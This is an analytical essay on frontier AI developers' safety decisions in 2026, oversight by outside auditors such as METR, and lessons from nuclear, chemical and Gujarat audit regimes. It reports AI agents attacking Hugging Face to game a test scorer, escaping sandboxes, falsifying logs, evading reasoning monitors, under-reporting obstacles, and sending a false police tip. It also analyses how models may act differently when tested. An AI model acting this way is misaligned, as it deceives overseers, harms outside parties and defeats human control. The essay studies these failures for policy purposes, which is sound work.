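Developers' stated reasons also need some caution, because developers choose which reasons to publish and would rather cite concern for safety than legal risk. The stated reason may still be true, but a decision is better evidence of why the developer made it when the likely motives would have led to different decisions.

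The clearest case of outside pressure is the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI restricted it at the government's request, before OpenAI knew about the breach. The breach and the alarm that followed therefore can't explain the decision. The case shows that OpenAI will delay a product when the government asks, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody asked.

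Astra's delay is better evidence that developers act on their own tests. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks, and OpenAI's safety framework called for stronger safeguards at that level of capability. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

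Still, this decision was not free of outside influence. OpenAI had admitted its part in the breach only 17 days earlier, and California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. A company might have delayed the model out of caution, to avoid a second scandal, or to stay within the law. The delay shows that a test result can matter, but not that the result would have been enough without the recent breach.

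The September pause helps distinguish OpenAI's response to an incident from its response to publicity. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives October 1 as the restart date, so the pause began around September 20, the day OpenAI found that a model had reached the internet. (One syndicated report dates the incident September 2, which doesn't fit an immediate 11-day pause.) Public anger about that incident couldn't have caused the pause, because the public didn't yet know about it.

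In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. In September, a model gained limited internet access, which OpenAI says it contained, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The severity of the September event can't explain the much stronger response. Between the two events, OpenAI had learned that a small escape could become an attack on another company, and it had come under pressure from the public and officials. The September pause therefore suggests that the events of the summer changed how OpenAI weighed the danger, but it doesn't show whether experience or outside pressure had more influence.

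The August pause is the least useful case for telling the explanations apart, because the breach, the publicity, the official inquiries and the worrying Astra tests all happened within about three weeks. Any one of them might have been enough to prompt the pause, and OpenAI gives both the breach and the tests as reasons.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. An agent that exceeds its permissions is dangerous, but customers also don't want one, so OpenAI could have shelved the model purely to protect its reputation with them. A decision made for that reason would still be good for safety, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model with a fault customers couldn't see.

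### Fear of the law, and hope for it

Fear of lawsuits probably mattered by August, when the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. But that fear also gives a company a reason to stay quiet, and The Tribune reported that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each of them is now a possible claimant or witness, so a wish to avoid lawsuits doesn't explain the disclosure well on its own. It makes more sense if OpenAI cared about the victims or thought investigators would find out anyway.

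Support for binding rules is weaker evidence than a pause, because a developer gives up nothing until a bill passes. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had not previously backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. In a September post about how AI was speeding up its research, OpenAI also wrote that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

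A company might ask for such laws because it wants help slowing a dangerous race, but it might also want to prevent stricter bills, replace varying state rules, or burden a competitor. A company with any of these motives could issue the same press release. OpenAI's choice of a rule that would bind its rivals fits the race models, in which developers would rather have everyone restrained than restrain only themselves. If OpenAI kept supporting a bill after Congress had strengthened it, that would be better evidence of its motives.

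### How long the caution lasted

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of about 25 days. They didn't stop all of its progress, but even if they had, they would have lengthened the 18-month race in Gan's model by less than a month. In the same model, the common rule that made the race much safer bound every lab and added 51 months. Axios wrote in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

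Some changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages because it considers live internet access too risky for now, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, though OpenAI says they found no easy way to do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found. The restart was publicly announced three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

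It is less clear that the shelved release raised OpenAI's standard for the next one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. According to OpenAI's safety report on the replacement, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

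These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been an improvement on the version that OpenAI shelved. But OpenAI had given the model's honesty in reporting its own work as a reason for the delay, and GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of this. Zvi, who blogs at thezvi, adds that similar scores may mean developers are falling behind, because more capable models need stronger safeguards.

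Competition continued throughout. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that the two models were level on one broad measure of capability. OpenAI had stopped some of its most important training twice in three months and was still near the front, which weakens one argument against pausing unilaterally. It doesn't show that a company could pause for a year and keep its place. The National reported at the end of November that Amodei was delaying an update to Claude, so the releases may not have ended the caution.

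### Developers that changed less

Every American developer has faced general alarm about AI, and the bills in Congress would cover the largest of them. Yet xAI has changed less than OpenAI, which suggests that this pressure is not enough on its own.

There is much less sign that outside pressure has moved xAI. In June, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The company released Grok 4.5 in July and had reached Grok 4.7 by December. Its head, Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord and proposed in September that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. That proposal could be valuable, but it requires half a dozen rivals to agree, whereas xAI could have improved its own testing without them.

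In December, the safety company Gray Swan published tests of how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results.

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
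| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two companies that had paused training took the top seven places. Their incidents may have made them work harder on the problem, but they may already have been ahead, and there are no earlier scores for comparison. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Google's result is for one of its Flash models, and its more advanced Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Customers have a reason to want that protection, because the attacks are aimed at them.

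Meta is harder to classify. Before the breach, its grade in the index rose after it published a more detailed framework that covers loss of control. It later signed the White House Accord but stayed out of the Paris call that Anthropic and OpenAI joined.

Chinese developers faced different pressure because they answer mainly to their own government. As of June, neither Alibaba nor Z.ai had published a safety framework, and the index's reviewers criticised both for leaving existential safety to government guidance. In Gray Swan's tests, models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, but so were models from Nvidia, an American company. All of these models were open, so openness or the developers' priorities may explain the results better than nationality.

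OpenAI and Anthropic also published more about their incidents and pauses than most of their rivals did. Outsiders could not distinguish a developer that quietly stopped a training run in August from one that had carried on.

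## Whether outsiders can see enough to judge

Auditors, judges and worried voters need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good test of whether they have one, because the conditions were unusually favourable. The investigators were experts, OpenAI cooperated, and the agents had left an enormous written record.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

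METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names its investigators as Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them and decided how much they could examine. On July 29, 2026, the two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigation, one of which OpenAI had added. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

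OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The team eventually received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Cotra said the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't learn how intricately the agents had organised themselves until the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

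METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test can't be hacked in the way the test requires. The agents wanted to cheat but believed the automated scorer would check how they got their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined it partly to help one another. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from the damage to its systems.

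### What METR couldn't check

The day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that this kind of investigation should answer. The agreed scope omitted three topics on that list, the ones that matter most to someone worried about extinction: whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

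The investigation also did not cover the agents' use of message boards in training since May, their attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express. He thought the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

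METR couldn't run experiments on the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. But it meant METR couldn't test whether the agents would still attack under different instructions.

The amount of text was another problem. The AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made many mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

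OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that the report noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But an investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had to weigh that concern.

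### Incidents that outsiders found first

Outsiders sometimes find an incident without any inside access. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki.

Other incidents are harder to recognise. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder through a police website and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The tip gave no name or contact details, so an officer would have had little reason to suspect an AI company. Philadelphia police disclosed the incident in a press release. Anthropic said the real consequences of these incidents were minimal.

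Discoveries like these are a useful check on what developers report, but outsiders can make them only when an agent leaves traces outside the company. An agent that switches off a monitor on the company's own network leaves no such traces.

### Why tests and monitoring can mislead

Some evidence supports the worry that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the models thought they were talking to. When they thought they were talking to employees of AI labs, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average.

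A test could be ruined if suspecting it had a larger effect on the model's behavior. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in one of every 100 long tasks, but in only one of every 1,000 when it suspects a test. An evaluator who runs 500 tasks would have about a 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once if the model didn't suspect a test, and about a 39% chance if it did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

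Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This was very useful in the Hugging Face case, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to produce it regardless of what it was doing. But the method may be getting less effective. Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones.

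The record of a model's actions isn't completely reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries the agents had falsified. All the examples it found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. Company monitoring has had weaknesses too. Besides the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found at OpenAI, METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, that found others. Developers can repair the weaknesses testers report, so these exercises are among the more useful things outsiders do.

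Some tests have also become too easy. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 98, the difference could be luck, even if the second model is far better at harder work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly "saturated", meaning that the newest models score near the maximum. METR used those benchmarks to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. That range means Anthropic made between about 13 months and almost three years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the past year.

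### Looking inside before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models shortly before release was inadequate. The incidents of 2026 supported this, since they mostly arose in training, testing or internal use.

Shortly before the Hugging Face breach, evaluators with inside access anticipated a danger of this kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

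METR later examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That came to about 140 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI. METR's staff saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up. It also understood that AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of model training alone, so this was not full recursive self-improvement.

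Someone who tested only public models could easily have missed the change in pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models METR studied had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

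The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

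Anthropic had some basis for its public wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader would probably have imagined a wider margin. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

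Outsiders can spot a weak argument with less access than this. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample. Missing facts are much harder to spot. A reader with only the public August report could not have known that the private estimate was so close to two.

### Secrets worth keeping

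Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

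I find the second reason fairly persuasive. If the danger comes partly from a race, a report that helps every competitor speed up could do more harm than good. Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives thieves another place to try to steal them from. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

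But these reasons only justify keeping information from rivals and thieves. A government official bound to secrecy could read METR's full report of about 100 pages and tell the public whether the evidence supports its conclusions. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

The same reasons justify some refusals better than others. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The records may be sensitive, but METR could have checked Anthropic's public figure of about 6% for safety work without publishing the records.

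Secrecy also makes it harder to develop better tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests. An evaluator could therefore read all of a developer's files and still not know whether its next model was safe. Other researchers can help improve the methods only if they can see the evidence and debate it.

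### What would narrow the gap

According to The Decoder, METR responded to the Hugging Face breach by urging companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. In October it also proposed private interviews with staff and prompt publication. The table shows how much of this Anthropic and OpenAI had done by December.

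| What outsiders need | What it could show | What developers have offered | What they have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access during training | How a fault develops, while there is time to fix it | OpenAI agreed to give METR samples from its largest reinforcement-learning run | The origins of the July behavior were outside METR's investigation |
| Logs of agents' actions | Incidents that leave no trace outside the company | OpenAI shared transcripts from the week of the breach | Transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure |
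| Interviews with staff | Differences between the records and what people do | Anthropic arranged about 15 interviews on automated research | Those interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics |
| Measures of automated research | How quickly the danger may be growing | Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data | Most of the key evidence, from the public; the check on computing power, from METR too |

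Interviews may be the most valuable of these. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, because auditors most need access to people. METR's experience partly supports his view. It learned a great deal from documents, but its understanding of what was holding back Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information.

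Working closely with a company's staff can also make an auditor reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the idea of seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. Rotating evaluators between companies might also help, though each new team would lose time learning how a company works.

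Control over publication has been harder to settle. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report from the document alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The terms Anthropic announced for METR in October removed that veto.

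All of this access was voluntary, so outsiders know most about the companies that allowed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for its study in the spring. xAI was not among them, and outsiders have no comparable evidence for judging whether its internal models are safer or more dangerous than those of the other companies.

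## What outside pressure did in other hazardous industries

Leaders of other dangerous industries have also promised to do better after an accident, and researchers have had decades to study whether they did. American nuclear operators and chemical companies each set up a voluntary safety program after a disaster, with different results. A public register of toxic emissions provides evidence about disclosure, and an experiment with factory auditors in India provides evidence about auditing.

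### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants with help from people who run other plants. About three decades later, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

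INPO gives each plant a score. The company's chief executive hears the criticism in person and must attend a meeting where the heads of nuclear companies discuss the results. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO in its first 15 years persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over one hundred interviews to explain how nuclear plant safety changed after the Three Mile Island accident. He described safety practices before the accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force for change. His title refers to the fact that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the companies, so careful operators had good reason to worry about careless ones.

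Insurance added to the pressure. Nuclear companies insure their reactors through a collective insurer, which considers INPO's scores when it sets a plant's insurance costs. A bad inspection could therefore cost a company money even if nothing had gone wrong.

Nuclear plants also faced a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to the paper, INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the NRC, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

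Rees also thought it helped that government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. Most American utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. It could also tell other operators what had gone wrong without giving away a commercial advantage.

Some sources give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) argues that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works because of top executives' involvement and harsh but private peer review, rather than federal authority and penalties. The head of American Electric Power, which owned the Cook nuclear station, said he always knew what was going on at its two reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*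 (1996), the watchdog group POGO also judged the NRC to be weak. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not yet made, across at least 62 plants.

These accounts can be reconciled. A regulator that is slow to enforce routine improvements can still frighten a company it could shut down. INPO rarely turned to the NRC, but the threat of doing so may still have mattered, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. Peer review probably found most of the problems, while the NRC gave executives another reason to fix them.

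Nobody can say exactly how much safer INPO made the industry, because every American nuclear operator took part, leaving no similar group of non-members for comparison. Other things were changing too. The presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island also recommended changes to the NRC, staff training and emergency planning, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

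The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission set up after the 2010 spill, suggested INPO as a model for oil companies. It wanted chief executives to press one another to improve. But it called self-policing "an important supplement to government oversight", a much smaller role than the White House Accord gives it in AI.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

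In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that such codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

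The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care program in October 1989 and required all members to join. The program had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but no targets for how much pollution a company should cut. Under one of its codes, members were supposed to make an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but King and Lenox point out that a company could do this by using less paper in its offices.

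Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often limits how far competitors can punish one another. AI developers that tried to enforce a joint safety standard might run into the same problem.

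King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, using government records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant that released more than this scored badly, and a company improved if its average score got better from one year to the next.

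Members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant amount. The gap was no longer significant in a stricter test that King and Lenox ran to control for lasting differences between companies. But few companies joined or left the program during the period, so that test had little data for detecting an effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't make its members cut pollution faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

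They also looked at whether the program had changed the pace of reductions across the whole industry. After it began, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. Critics may have focused more on companies outside the program, or members may have reported their early emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

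*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses three ways self-regulation programs in general go wrong. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may relax once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may leave the work to others while sharing the benefits (free riding). The data on Responsible Care fit adverse selection, since members polluted more than other companies in the same line of business. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), which studied the program for an Australian research council, had already found similar collective-action problems.

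King and Lenox thought the program could even work as a "smoke screen", because a careless company could point to the same code as a careful one. Without the program, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

They also compared chemical companies with fishermen who agree to limit their catch. If the fish run out, every fisherman loses his living, so the agreement has to protect the fish. Responsible Care was protecting the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve through public relations without reducing pollution. Frontier developers share a reputation too, and a joint promise could calm the public whether or not it changed how they train their models.

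In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care had failed to reduce members' pollution, but they found fewer accidents at members' plants. This matters for AI because people mostly fear accidents and misuse rather than steady, ongoing harm. A voluntary code may do some good that doesn't show up in emissions data.

By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and a compulsory security program that required third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. King thinks effective programs usually have an outside threat, impartial checks on members, and a way to revise the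 rules. The table compares the two industries with AI.

| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals under the original Responsible Care | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities in about 2011 | About 180 members | About five leading American developers |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Ordinary commercial rivalry | An intense race |
| Who checks | INPO and the NRC | The company itself | Mostly evaluators that the developer chose |
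| What a careless company risks | Criticism from peers, dearer insurance, closure | Expulsion, which had never happened | Bad publicity and lawsuits, but no penalty under the Accord |

INPO probably benefited from the small number of companies in the nuclear industry. AI also has few companies, but they compete much more fiercely. INPO's method would also be hard to copy, because OpenAI would have to let Anthropic's engineers study its training systems, which contain many of the secrets it most wants to keep from them.

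### Publishing each factory's emissions

King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because companies had to report their pollution. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal. It requires factories with at least ten full-time workers to report their annual releases of any listed chemical they handle in large enough amounts. The original law didn't require them to release less.

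The government first published the emissions figures in 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton compared how the reporting companies' shares moved that day with his estimate of how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. On average, the companies lost value by this measure. Investors had evidently learned something new from the figures, or expected customers, neighbours and regulators to react to them.

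In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most on the news went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can change behavior without a rule about the behavior itself, but it doesn't prove that the fall in share prices caused the cuts. The companies with the worst news may also have faced more pressure from neighbours and regulators. Some may have had an unusually bad year and returned to normal in the next. King and Lenox found that the dirtiest companies tended to improve fastest. They considered both explanations, and the possibility that these companies still had cheap improvements to make.

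Toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly 50% over the period King and Lenox studied. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The inventory probably contributed to the pressure, but it was not the only source. Companies report their own figures, so some of the fall could come from changes in how they measured or estimated emissions.

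The inventory names each factory and uses a common unit, and current AI disclosure does neither. California's annual summary of AI incidents won't name the companies, so if it reports 12 serious incidents, investors won't be able to tell whose shares to sell.

A common unit also has to account for severity. In raw totals, a factory that released 1,000 pounds of food coloring would look as dirty as one that released 1,000 pounds of chlorine gas, so King and Lenox weighted the chemicals. They took their weights from federal rules on spills, which require emergency action after a release of one pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic, but only after 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem if it gave a false visa application the same weight as an attack on another company. The developer that looked hardest for small incidents might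 then appear to be the most dangerous.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper were that auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and that no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

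Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system produced very unreliable reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, but independent engineers who measured it found that 59% were.

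The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, into a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
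- In the second year, the most accurate auditors got 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate got 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. The table compares the two groups near or after the end of the trial.

| Measure | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for the air pollutant that fell just under its limit | 73% | 39% |
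| Engineers' readings for the same pollutant that fell just under its limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings truly within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | About 60% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that couldn't choose or pay them. The new incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than only attracting more honest auditors.

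The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings usually vary. This estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They kept those readings in the main estimate because they had evidence that they were real.

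However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and the change could easily have been due to chance. Honest reports reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator punished those hardest. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when it found pollution below one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit.

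This supports backing AI auditors with an official who can punish developers. It also suggests that an official who reserves penalties for the worst cases may do little about moderate failures, which may be the only warning in AI.

The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had their own effect. But Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on one another. A higher fee might just be extra profit if nobody checked the work, and checks would do less if an auditor could still win clients by being lenient.

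Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of about $7,300 per factory and costs of about $1,300. They warned that the effects could fade if the engineers who did the checking began to collude with auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator helped with the design from the start. An AI regulator created because developers lobbied for it might be less enthusiastic.

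### How AI differs

Frontier developers are easier to watch than Gujarat's roughly 20,000 regulated factories because there are only a few of them. But random checks work less well with so few. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor with 15 factories has about a 96% chance of at least one recheck in a year, while an auditor with two AI developers has a 36% chance. Rechecking every AI audit would solve this, and would be affordable with five developers. It is harder to make random assignment of auditors work, because it does little good if only two or three organisations are competent to do the audits.

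A second audit team might also repeat the first team's mistake. The engineers in Gujarat could measure soot with standard equipment. AI evaluators have no comparably settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may behave better if it suspects a test. Rechecks would catch an evaluator who invented a result more reliably than one who honestly used a bad test.

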